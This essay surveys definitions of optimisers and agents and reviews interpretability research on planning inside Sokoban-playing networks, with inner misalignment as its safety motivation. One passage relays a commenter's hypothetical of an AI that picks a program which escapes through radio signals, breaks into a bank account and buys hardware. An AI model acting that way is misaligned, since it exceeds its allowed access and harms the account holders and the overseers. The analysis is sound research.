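The bottle cap fails this test because making it two millimetres wider gives a good cap for a different bottle, but no small change makes it good at cooling a room or winning at chess. The liver does a little better, since small chemical signals can change what it does. The hormone glucagon makes it release sugar into the blood, and insulin makes it store sugar. But the range is narrow, and no hormone can make a liver work towards an unrelated goal, such as raising its owner's income.

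The words "very wide variety" are too vague to settle whether a chess program is an optimiser. If we reverse the sign of the score that the program gives to each position, it plays to lose. With other small changes, it plays to keep its queen or to fill one side of the board with pawns. None of these changes will make it produce paperclips, because it represents nothing except chess. If the definition requires objectives of every kind, the program is not an optimiser, even though it searches through millions of positions. If objectives about chess are enough, we need a reason why objectives about bottles are not enough for the cap. One possible reason is that the program can pursue a vast number of objectives on the same board, while the cap can be a good or bad fit for only a few bottles. That is a difference of degree, so a programmer would still have to choose a threshold.

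Where we make the change also matters. In a heating system with a thermostat, we can raise the target temperature by turning the dial. We can also make the sensor read five degrees too low, and the system will heat the room to five degrees above the dial setting. A commenter on Flint's essay remarked that changing what a system senses can retarget it in this way more easily than changing what it acts with. If we damage the heater, the room may get colder, but the system doesn't steer toward the lower temperature.

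The author later dropped the requirement that an optimiser score well on something, because people can fail badly at what they are trying to do. His example was someone who starts a war to improve the world and makes it much worse. But without that requirement, an idle laptop seems to count as an optimiser. Adding a few lines of gradient descent would make it optimise almost any objective we can write down, and those lines are far shorter than a description of the laptop.

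He ended with an informal version that doesn't have this fault. An optimiser performs well on some objective *for a reason that generalises*, meaning that an explanation of its success would help someone build or understand systems that succeed at many other things. As a test, he suggested explaining the system to somebody who isn't clever enough to have invented it, then seeing whether that person can build optimisers for other goals. This version depends on how the system works as well as what it does, and it excludes the toaster, since knowing how a hot wire browns bread is little help with anything else. It is hard to apply to a trained network, whose success nobody may be able to explain.

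The author also doubted that the definition mattered much for safety. He imagined an alien drone that conquers planets by reflex alone. No short change would make it good at anything else, so it isn't an optimiser by his definition, but it would be just as dangerous as one.

### Changing what actions do

We can also keep the goal fixed and change the effects of a system's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

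One method uses causal diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues, but adds a second node for each variable, such as the position of a switch or the temperature of a room. This node represents the variable's *mechanism*, the rule by which its causes determine it. We then change one mechanism at a time. If changing how the switch affects the temperature also changes the rule for operating the switch, we draw an arrow from the first mechanism to the second and take this arrow as evidence of an agent.

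Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on below 20°C and off above it, and we replace the heater with a cooler, so that "on" now makes the room colder. A person working the switch by hand would soon notice and start to do the opposite. The thermostat keeps turning the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room even colder. The thermostat is not an agent, because its rule stays the same when the effect of its action changes.

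But the thermostat passes if we include the process that designed it. If "on" had always cooled the room, the engineer would have built a thermostat that switches on when the room is too warm, so the rule would have been different *because* the consequences were different. The test gives opposite results for the same device, depending on whether we make the change before or after the engineer designs it.

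The cap and the liver behave in the same way. This table applies the test to them, with some invented changes:

| Thing | What we change | Does the thing alone respond? | Does it respond if we include what produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | "On" cools the room | No | Yes, the engineer reverses the rule |
| Bottle cap | Water dissolves the plastic | No | Yes, the designer picks another material |
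| Liver | Turning ammonia into urea harms the body | No | Yes, selection favours a different liver |
| Liver | Employers pay more to people with liver failure | No | No |

The last row is encouraging because it gives the answer that the counterfactual test couldn't. Livers evolved long before anyone had an employer, so changing how a liver affects income doesn't change the liver itself.

The two columns of answers roughly match the distinction Hubinger and colleagues drew between a goal and a purpose. A thing that responds only when we include its designer has a purpose, and the designer cared about the consequences, not the thing itself. A thing that responds by itself is a better candidate for having a goal. The answer's dependence on the design process is therefore useful as long as we report both results, but misleading if we include the design process and then call the bottle cap an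 agent.

Kenton and colleagues also separate ends from means by checking whether the policy still responds to an outcome once that outcome no longer affects anything else. If money could buy nothing, Filan would presumably stop adjusting his work to earn more, so money is a means for him. If clean blood made no difference to health or to descendants, selection would not favour livers that cleaned it. So when we include evolution, this test picks out leaving descendants, the last link in the chain, whereas Neander's rule picks out what the liver itself contributes.

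It is hard to separate a trained controller's own response to change from the response of its training. Suppose we swap the effects of "left" and "right" in a maze and then train a new controller. It will learn to press the other button, but so would a controller made entirely of simple reflexes, because gradient descent does the adapting. If we instead swap the buttons after training, any change in behaviour must come from the controller itself. This second experiment is much closer to Filan's question.

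A real optimiser can still fail the second experiment if it doesn't find out about the change. Alice, in the room with the button, would keep pressing it after someone secretly reversed what it did. A route planner keeps recommending a road that closed this morning if nobody has updated its map. Both would change what they do if they had the new information. We could give it to them, but for a neural network we would need to know what counts as giving it information. This is the problem that came up earlier with Alice, of working out how an agent represents the world.

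It can also be unclear whether a learning program's policy has changed. If the two slot machines swap payouts, UCB will eventually switch to the one that now pays better, but it still uses the same formula to turn past payouts into a choice. Its policy has changed if we treat the earlier plays as part of how the policy formed, but not if we treat them as observations that a fixed policy takes into account. So even when we fully understand the algorithm and no designer is involved, the answer depends on how we separate a system from its history.

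### Measuring the response

A verdict of "agent" or "not an agent" doesn't distinguish a weak pursuit of a goal from a strong one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) offer a scale in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They count a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps us to predict its choices. For one choice among n options, the calculation compares the best such prediction with a blind guess:

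G = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a)] + log₂ n.

Here a is the option the system chooses, and π_β(a) is the probability that a hypothetical imperfect optimiser would choose it. This optimiser favours options with higher utility, and β sets how strongly. E is the average over the system's actual choices.

If a thermostat always switches a heater on or off as needed to keep the room comfortable, we can predict every choice, and it scores 1 bit. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, it scores about 0.53 bits, and a switch that flips at random scores 0. A bottle cap also scores 0, because it has only one option and there is nothing to predict. A chess program that always finds the single best of 30 moves scores log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, for each move. A system therefore scores higher for pursuing a goal through many difficult choices than through a few easy ones.

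Rescaling the utilities changes which β gives the best predictions but not the score, so the measure avoids one fault of the earlier attempts to include utilities. The score is also zero if the system's choices don't affect the goal, because the imagined optimiser then has no reason to prefer one option to another.

But the score always refers to a particular goal or range of goals. The toy with the red and blue lights scores a full bit for the goal of shining exactly as it does. The measure has the same trouble with the liver as Oesterheld's formula. Filan's income and his health, taken as goals, predict equally well that the liver will clear ammonia, so they get the same score. The experiment in which employers reward liver failure would distinguish the two goals, but the measure uses only the choices that the system makes in the world as we have described it.

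For the same reason, two systems that make the same choices in the same situations get the same score, however they arrive at those choices. A program that finds the best chess move by searching scores no higher than a printed list of the best move for every position.

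## Is being an optimiser a matter of the algorithm inside?

The chess program differs from the printed list of best moves only in how it arrives at them. Hubinger and colleagues base their definition on this kind of difference. For them, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it physically carries out, not on its results. An optimiser must have

- a *search space*, the range of things it could choose, such as outputs, plans or strategies;
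- a *search* through that space for things that score well, which must take place inside the system;
- an *objective function* that supplies the scores and that the system *explicitly represents*.

A chess program has a set of possible move sequences, a procedure for going through them and a rule for scoring the positions they lead to. A bottle cap has none of these, although its designer had all three.

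The objective that a system uses can differ from the one its behaviour suggests. In the mazes with red doors, for example, the controller that searches for anything red seems to be looking for doors. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve its *behavioural objective*. More formally, it is the result of perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Every system, even a brick, has a behavioural objective, but only a system that searches also has an objective that it uses. Once training is over, a controller's actions no longer depend on the reward its programmers wrote, but if it is an optimiser, they do depend on the objective inside it.

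### What counts as searching?

Networks that label photographs typically end by scoring every possible label and outputting the one with the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues don't in general count these networks as optimisers, yet the labels are a range of options, picking the highest score is a very short search, and the scores estimate how well each label fits. If this is enough to make a network an optimiser, almost any network that makes a choice is one.

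We could set a stricter requirement, for example that the system look further into some options because of what it found when it examined others. A chess program does this when it drops an unpromising line of play and spends the time on a better one. But on any one turn UCB, Filan's own example of an optimisation algorithm, only picks the slot machine with the highest score. It would meet the stricter requirement only if we counted its successive plays as the search, and those happen outside the program, at the slot machines.

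Algebra raises a different difficulty. A program can minimise (x² − 2)² by setting the slope to zero, as in the previous section. The slope is zero at x = 0, √2 and −√2, so the program still has to compare the function's values at these points, which are 4, 0 and 0, and discard x = 0. That is a search among three candidates. For (x − 3)², the same method gives only x = 3, so there is nothing to compare. The program therefore searches in one case and not in the other, although it follows the same method and finds the lowest value both times.

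A program could also try answers at random until one works. Unlike the program that solves (x − 3)² exactly, it seems to meet the definition, because it has a range of options, a search, and a rule that scores each option as right or wrong. A commenter on Joar Skalse's *Two senses of optimizer* doubted, though, that such a program would be an optimiser.

### Where is the objective?

A thermostat has an explicit objective, since its dial setting represents the temperature it should maintain. But it isn't an optimiser by this definition, because it never compares options.

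People are harder to classify. Someone choosing a holiday is certainly searching, since they compare places and imagine what each would be like. But nobody has found a particular part of the brain that stores a formula for rating holidays, and people often can't say why they preferred one place to another. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless write of an objective function stored in the human brain. One reader asked whether people are a central example, and whether trained networks would represent their objectives any more explicitly than people do. The reader expected the answer to depend on how engineers build AI. The objective may be easy to find if they assemble a system from many parts with separate jobs, but it may be about as explicit as ours if they mostly enlarge networks with a simple overall design.

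A looser requirement would be that something inside the system ranks the options, and that changing this ranking would change which option the system chooses. People would probably meet it. But the ranking might depend on weights throughout a network, and an inspector would have to identify the ranking before knowing whether the system had an objective.

### Answers worked out in advance

Suppose a chess program searches for the best move in each of a million positions, and we train a network to reproduce its choices. The trained network takes a position as input and produces a move after a fixed series of calculations. If it only reuses and adapts what the program found, it is the product of a search and not an optimiser, however well it plays.

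Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* names these two approaches. *Direct* optimisation works out the answer to the problem at hand, while *amortised* optimisation uses a function that training has fitted to past data. A direct optimiser such as the chess program can use another minute to examine more moves, but the network has already finished. A summary of Beren's post treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Many real chess engines fall in between, searching through moves directly but using a trained network to judge the positions at the end of each line.

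Hubinger and colleagues chose search because they worry about systems that push consistently towards an unsafe objective, and they assumed that a system that searches would have an objective coherent enough to produce such a push. In a footnote they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The trained chess network is a reason to doubt that search is necessary, since the network would push towards winning almost as consistently as the program it copied. Skalse, one of their co-authors, gives a reason to doubt that search is sufficient.

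### Solving a problem and changing the world

Skalse points out that people use "optimizer" both for a system that solves a stated mathematical problem and for one that steers its surroundings. A linear program solver is the first kind. Given a bakery's prices, flour supply and oven hours, it could work out the most profitable mix of bread and cakes and print the quantities. If someone connected its output to a robot's controls, there would be no reason to expect the robot to steer its surroundings in any particular direction.

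A simple reinforcement learning program can do the reverse. It keeps a table of how well each action has turned out in each situation, and gradually comes to steer its surroundings towards reward. According to Skalse, it runs no optimisation algorithm inside. (It does pick the action with the highest entry in its table, so the problem of the photograph labels comes up here too.)

Skalse objects to arguments that switch from one meaning of "optimiser" to the other. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that a powerful AI built only to answer questions might optimise its own internal computations and could end up pursuing goals in the world. Skalse accepts that such an AI might be very good at solving problems, but sees no argument that it would therefore begin to steer anything.

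A commenter offered an argument based on an AI that looks for the program that will answer a question fastest, and predicts how long each candidate would take. One candidate might send electricity through the computer in a way that produces radio signals, use these to reach a nearby router, break into a bank account and order better hardware. If that program really would finish sooner, the AI would choose it. But the commenter also noted that designers could prevent this by having the AI rank programs by a fixed estimate of their speed that ignores any outside help. The argument therefore works for some designs and not for others, much as Skalse suggested.

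Another commenter called the distinction an illusion, because every solver runs on a physical computer and has to rearrange the matter in it. Skalse answered that a program that solves linear programs is different from one that optimises the state of the computer it runs on, and that the former might even be better at linear programs. A third participant added that a system that steers its surroundings has to bring about a certain state of them systematically, not just affect them. This seems right, since a solver can warm the room slightly without steering it towards a particular temperature.

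Hubinger agreed that a solver won't generally turn itself into something that steers. But he thought gradient descent could make that change from outside, producing a solver early in training and a system that steers later. He also proposed keeping "optimizer" for anything that runs a search and using "agent" for an optimiser that searches over *its own* possible actions. The bakery's solver would then be an optimiser but not an agent, while a program that searches for its next chess move would be both.

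### Selection, control and maps

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes systems by how they get at their options. A *selection* process can try an option, see how good it is and try another, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process has one attempt, and everything it does along the way counts. *Control vs Selection*, a post that builds on Demski's, compares two ways to find a target in space. A heat-seeking missile flies towards the heat. Someone with a device that teleports them anywhere and back could try one place after another until they found the target.

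Gradient descent is selection because nobody minds if its early guesses are bad, whereas playing slot machines is control because a bad play costs money even if it provides information. The distinction also explains why Yudkowsky's bits are easier to count for some systems than for others. A selection process comes with its own range of options, so we can compare its final choice with a random one. A missile follows a single path, so we have to imagine the alternatives and decide which to include.

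Demski noticed that Hubinger and colleagues had limited themselves to selection, and he was not sure they should have. That restriction leaves out plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without any obvious representation of a target. He thought that control alone might produce severe misalignment, though not through an explicit plan to deceive anyone. He also suspected that systems start to resemble agents before they begin to search.

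Wentworth thinks it is more useful to ask where the options are. In *Search in territory vs search in map*, he imagines searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. We could use a balance to compare each rock with the reference weight and with the best rock so far. This is a search in the *territory*, the world itself. Or we could weigh every rock, put the weights in a spreadsheet and go through the list. This is a search in a *map*, a model of the world, and it can follow the same steps.

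The spreadsheet takes more work, but we can use it again to find the lightest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight. The balance needs no numbers, so typing errors can't affect it. Several readers thought the two methods differed only in degree. For example, we could use the balance to sort the rocks beforehand, and their order would store information about them without a spreadsheet. One reader described a missile that follows GPS to the rough location of its target and then switches to its own sensors.

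| | Searches with an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | Solves a problem or steers (Skalse) | Selection or control (Demski) | Map or territory (Wentworth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Both, if it plays its own moves | Controls the game by selecting among moves | Map |
| Thermostat | No | Steers the temperature | Control | Territory |
| Guided missile | No, if it follows a formula | Steers its own course | Control | Territory, perhaps with the help of a map |

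The distinctions overlap, but they aren't the same. Demski counts natural selection as selection, yet it takes place in the territory, because it tries out variants by letting animals live or die. Wentworth also counts water flowing downhill as a search in the territory, so this category includes the rivers that earlier sections had difficulty excluding. Search in a map excludes them and is closest to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by searching internally. Having a map isn't enough either, because the missile has a model of its target but doesn't search. Wentworth ends by asking how one could recognise a map, or a search running on one, inside a physical system.

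### Could we check the code?

If being an optimiser depends on the algorithm, it seems reasonable to hope, as Filan did, that we could tell whether a program is an optimiser by reading its code. *Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, may seem to rule this out. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

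The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every program. Suppose we had a perfect test for programs that print a legal chess move. To find out whether some program Q ever finishes, we could write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result and then prints a legal move. The new program prints the move only if Q finishes, so our test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

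But "what a program computes" means only which outputs it gives for which inputs, so two programs that always give the same outputs must either both have a given property of what they compute or both lack it. The chess program and the printed list give the same outputs, but only the chess program contains a search, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to containing a search.

A search inside a program can still be hard to find. Some questions about code are easy, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, but others are as hard as the ones Rice proved undecidable. For example, if a program runs another program, Q, and begins a search only once Q finishes, no general procedure can tell us for every Q whether the search will ever begin. However, such results only rule out a test that is right about every program, and a programmer could manage with one that sometimes answers "don't know".

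A trained network is also much more limited than an arbitrary program. An ordinary network does a fixed number of calculations on each input and stops. A network that feeds its results back into itself still has a finite memory. If it has m bits of memory, follows fixed rules and gets an unchanging input, it must stop or start repeating itself within 2ᵐ steps, because it has at most 2ᵐ states. We could therefore, in principle, answer any precise question about its calculations by going through every case.

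Checking every possible input would take far too long in practice. A controller with only 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. It would also amount to running the controller, though on an isolated computer. Before starting, we would need a more precise question than "Does it contain a search?", because we haven't decided whether picking the highest of ten scores is a search.

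By the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, so knowing its output for every possible input wouldn't be enough to tell. We could list all those outputs in a *lookup table*, which would pass every behavioural test that the original system passed but would not be an optimiser, even if the original system was one.

Lookup tables quickly become too large to exist. Suppose a controller receives one yes-or-no observation at each step and can take account of everything it has observed so far. Its table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, which means about two million rows for the first 20 steps and 2.5 × 10³⁰ for the first 100. If a system of reasonable size performs well for 100 steps in many different situations, it must be doing something other than looking up complete answers.

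### From behaviour to structure

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) examines the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. According to *Agent structure problem*, Garrabrant raised the idea in 2019, and it became popular when Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on it. As a working hypothesis, Altair takes this structure to have three parts: a model of the world, a planner that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values for choosing the best result.

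Altair proposes imagining a large class of possible systems, running each of them in many environments, and discarding those that perform badly. The environments have to vary. If they were all simple mazes without loops, a system could always get out by following the left-hand wall, and we would learn nothing about agents. Lookup tables would pass this filter, so Altair also limits the length of a system's description. The limit must be high enough to allow at least one real agent, or no system that performs well will remain.

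The hope is to find a function ε such that every remaining system π satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

where struct(π) measures how much agent structure the system has, from 0 to 1. Here t is how long the system has run, δ is how far it falls short of ideal performance, and n is the limit on its length. If ε approaches zero as t grows and δ shrinks, then excellent performance over a long enough time guarantees agent structure. A programmer could then work out from a network's size and performance how much of this structure it must have, without looking inside.

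Nobody has proved this. Altair explains that it isn't a mathematical conjecture, because most of the objects in it, including struct, are still undefined. It may also be false, since there could be short systems that perform almost perfectly without anything like a planner. Altair would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof.

There is a proof for one of the three parts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain a model of its environment. They assume that

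- the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to;
- some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the state of the environment completely, and always acts in the same way given the same history and goal;
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

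Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that we can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075. With 10,001 steps, the maximum error falls to about 0.0075. But if P is 0.01, the error with 101 steps can be almost 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may know almost nothing about such a rare event.

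The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. We tell the agent to press a button and then push the door 20 times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens *at most k* times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens *more than k* times. The agent can't change how often the door opens, so it should bet on the likelier result. If k is 5, more than five openings have a 58% chance, so blue is best. If k is 6, at most six openings have a 61% chance, so red is best. We raise k until the agent switches from blue to red, which tells us that the door opens about 6 times in 20. Repeating this for every action and state reveals the whole environment.

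Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Why a model is not yet a search

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has several meanings in AI, from a program that generates video to a learned simulator. In the theorem it means only the probabilities, and an agent "contains" them if its choices determine them. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices. A lookup table with a row for every goal and every history would contain a world model in the same sense, because we could offer it the same bets. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists,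 not that the agent uses it to plan. Similarly, a street map contains enough information to find the shortest route between any two houses, but it doesn't compute the route.

The theorem also doesn't cover many systems that would worry Filan. It requires an agent that accepts a great variety of goals, so it doesn't apply to a controller that only heads for red things. It also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state, which Richens and colleagues prove can choose perfectly without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities. And an agent may have learned a good model but plan so badly that it fails the last assumption, so its poor results don't show that it has no model.

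In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes some of the assumptions. His version covers agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of the environment, as long as δ is less than one half. For agents that don't choose at random, he also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to master.

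One of Cifuentes's proofs shows how little planning an agent may need. In an environment it can't see properly, the agent can meet the goals in the proof by choosing correctly between two actions at the start and then moving at random. Only the first choice depends on the probabilities. Taking a long time carries no penalty, so the agent eventually reaches the right place and performs the right action often enough. Cifuentes remarks that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, and that the result might fail if goals had to be reached quickly.

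### Has anyone found the definition?

When Filan reviewed his post, he said he still knew of no definition that met his demand and didn't think the post had started a fruitful public discussion.

Later proposals have not filled the gap. *A new definition of optimizer* requires that a system succeed for a reason that generalises. This requirement refers to the mechanism, but it does not help with a network whose success nobody can explain.

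*Optimizer*, a page from Dovetail, tries to locate the part of a system that does the optimising. It compares two states of the system that differ only in one region. If one state leads to optimisation and the other doesn't, that is good evidence that the region does the optimising. But Filan with a working liver and Filan with a failed one also differ in only one region, and only the first goes on earning money. This test therefore implies that his liver optimises his bank balance, as the counterfactual test did. It also requires knowing how each state will develop, which usually means running the system.

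Altair's three-part structure is closer to what Filan asked for, because a model, a planner and a set of values are all parts of a mechanism. To use it as a test, someone would have to define struct(π) precisely enough to calculate it for a real network.

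## How can one tell whether a trained controller contains an optimiser?

Researchers have looked for planning inside trained networks without first agreeing on what an optimiser is. If an optimiser is a system that searches for options that score well, as Hubinger and colleagues hold, there are four things to look for in a controller:

- *Candidates:* it represents possible plans before it acts, ideally more than one.
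- *Evaluation:* it scores or ranks these plans by what they would lead to.
- *Choice:* it acts on the plan that comes out best.
- *Response:* if someone alters a plan or its score inside the controller, the action changes to match.

A route planner that finds routes of 12 and 15 kilometres and recommends the shorter one seems to have candidates, evaluation and choice. To check, we could change the 12 to 20 in its memory. If it then recommends the other route, the stored distances do decide the recommendation. We need all four marks because a plan can guide behaviour without any search. If we edit a tourist's printed itinerary, the tourist will go somewhere else, but following an itinerary doesn't involve comparing one day out with another.

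### Reading activations and changing them

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but every input produces a new set of *activations*, the numbers that the network calculates on the way to its output. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers. The usual kind gives each possible answer k a score,

score_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights for that answer. The dot means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score.

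Suppose a controller's network has two activations, 2 and 1, and a probe predicts the controller's next turn using the weights (1, 0) for "left" and (−1, 2) for "right". "Left" scores 2 and "right" scores −2 + 2 = 0, so the probe predicts "left". An *intervention* changes the activations while the network is running. If we add the weights for "right" to the activations, they become 1 and 3. "Left" now scores 1 and "right" scores 5, so the probe predicts "right". We then check whether the controller also turns right, which is the important result.

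A probe alone is weak evidence, partly because it may compute the answer itself from what the network stores about the input. Researchers therefore compare it with a probe given only the raw input, or with one trained on a network with random weights. The probe may also find information that the network never uses, just as we can tell the time from a flagpole's shadow even though nothing in the flagpole depends on the time.

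Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough change to the activations may break the network and make it act at random. Researchers need to check that the intervention changes the action in the intended direction more often than random changes of a similar size do.

### Pushing boxes

The most thorough work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

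In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. The network, called DRC, has layers that keep a separate set of activations for each square of the grid. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers run three times before each move, and the results carry over to the next move.

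Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new puzzles, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. Their network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. When they made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty ones. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The four marks would exclude it if it reached its moves without comparing plans. Improvement with extra thinking time can't show whether it compared them, because a network without any search might also improve by refining rough first estimates.

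In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of a DRC network. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes used only the 32 activations belonging to that square, yet they did far better than probes given the raw puzzle.

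Drawn as arrows on the grid, the readings usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its eventual actions steadily better. In some levels the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues present it as qualitative evidence, and a network could also correct its plans by rules of thumb.

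They then tested how the network responded to tampering on levels with a short route, which it normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same, with random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, with random weights |
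|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied widely from one set of random weights to another, so the comparison for boxes in the first layer is fairly weak evidence. The other comparisons are hard to explain unless the arrows guide the network's moves. This establishes that the network represents a plan and follows it, as the tourist does with the itinerary, but not that it scores one plan against another.

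### A plan without a search?

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) explicitly distinguish a plan from a search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, whereas a search must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. They trained their own DRC network and tested it on much harder levels than those Bush and colleagues had designed.

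Their results show how much prediction and influence can differ. In the table, accuracy is an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. Steering is the share of cases in which changing the activations changed the network's action accordingly.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Where the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
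| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Altering this reading rarely changes what the network does, so the accuracy figures alone are not enough to show that the network chooses its next box and then acts on that choice.

Steering the boxes often failed when the new direction would have trapped a box. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5% when the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. The network may have been rejecting bad plans, which would suggest that it evaluates them. But Taufeeque and colleagues had changed the activations on only one square, and they suggest that contradictory information on the other squares may have caused the failures.

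They looked directly for evaluation, but no probe could read the value of each plan. They also compared the network with A\*, a standard search program. The network did not need more time to compute on levels where A\* had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a plan by rules of thumb and does not search.

Giving the network six waiting steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it would otherwise push its first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan covered the remaining boxes. Waiting gave it time to extend the plan far enough to avoid this mistake.

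Training also produced behaviour that gives the network this time. Early in a level, the player often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers the reward by 0.1. During these circles, the accuracy of the plan rises by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar moments elsewhere. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start of a level removes about three quarters of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, and these networks replaced many of their circles with standing still. In Sober's terms, training seems to have selected the circles for the time they provide, with the walking as a by-product.

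### How the plan grows

A year later, much of the same team worked out how the network builds its plans and found that they did not need probes (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square. Many channels represent movement in a single direction. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box right when the box is on that square.

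They classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Repeatedly erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%. Changing the plan channels for boxes and for the player redirected the next action in 88.1% of cases. The earlier probes had done worse because they also drew on channels that correlated with the plan but did not influence it.

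The network's weights then reveal a procedure:

1. The network puts positive numbers near boxes, targets and the player.
2. Small sets of weights copy these numbers to neighbouring squares, extending a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. They prefer to continue straight and turn less readily.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the extension. The negative numbers also spread back along a route that leads nowhere and erase it.
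4. When two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network represented both routes at first, but one was slightly stronger and eliminated the other within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This is evidence that the network represents candidate routes and chooses between them, and it shows which part of the network makes the choice.

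The researchers conclude that the network contains an internal optimiser that acts in an environment, and so that such optimisers exist. They treat the numbers in the plan channels as a learned measure of value. This measure differs from the training reward, which falls by 0.1 with every step, because it doesn't take a route's length into account. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this to make the player take the longer route.

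The network can favour shorter plans without measuring them, just as two teams digging tunnels through a mountain will usually end up using the shorter one if they agree to use whichever opens first. This counts as evaluation if better plans only have to beat worse ones reliably because of where they lead, but not if the network has to calculate a score for each complete plan. The broader definition needs some limit, since water spreading through a maze also finds the shortest way out. Unlike the water, the network represents moves before making them and removes routes that would fail. It is the best case so far of an internal optimiser in a trained controller, but anyone who requires an explicitly represented objective can still reject it.

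The work also comes close to the check Filan wanted. The weights that extend a route are the same for every level, whereas an experiment on activations covers only the inputs that someone tries. Understanding these weights let the team predict what changing them would do. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, where routes are short. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let it keep longer routes intact and solve a 40-by-40 level.

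However, the network was unusually easy to interpret, with about 1.3 million weights and activations laid out like the board. The same mechanism appeared in four other networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an arbitrary network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

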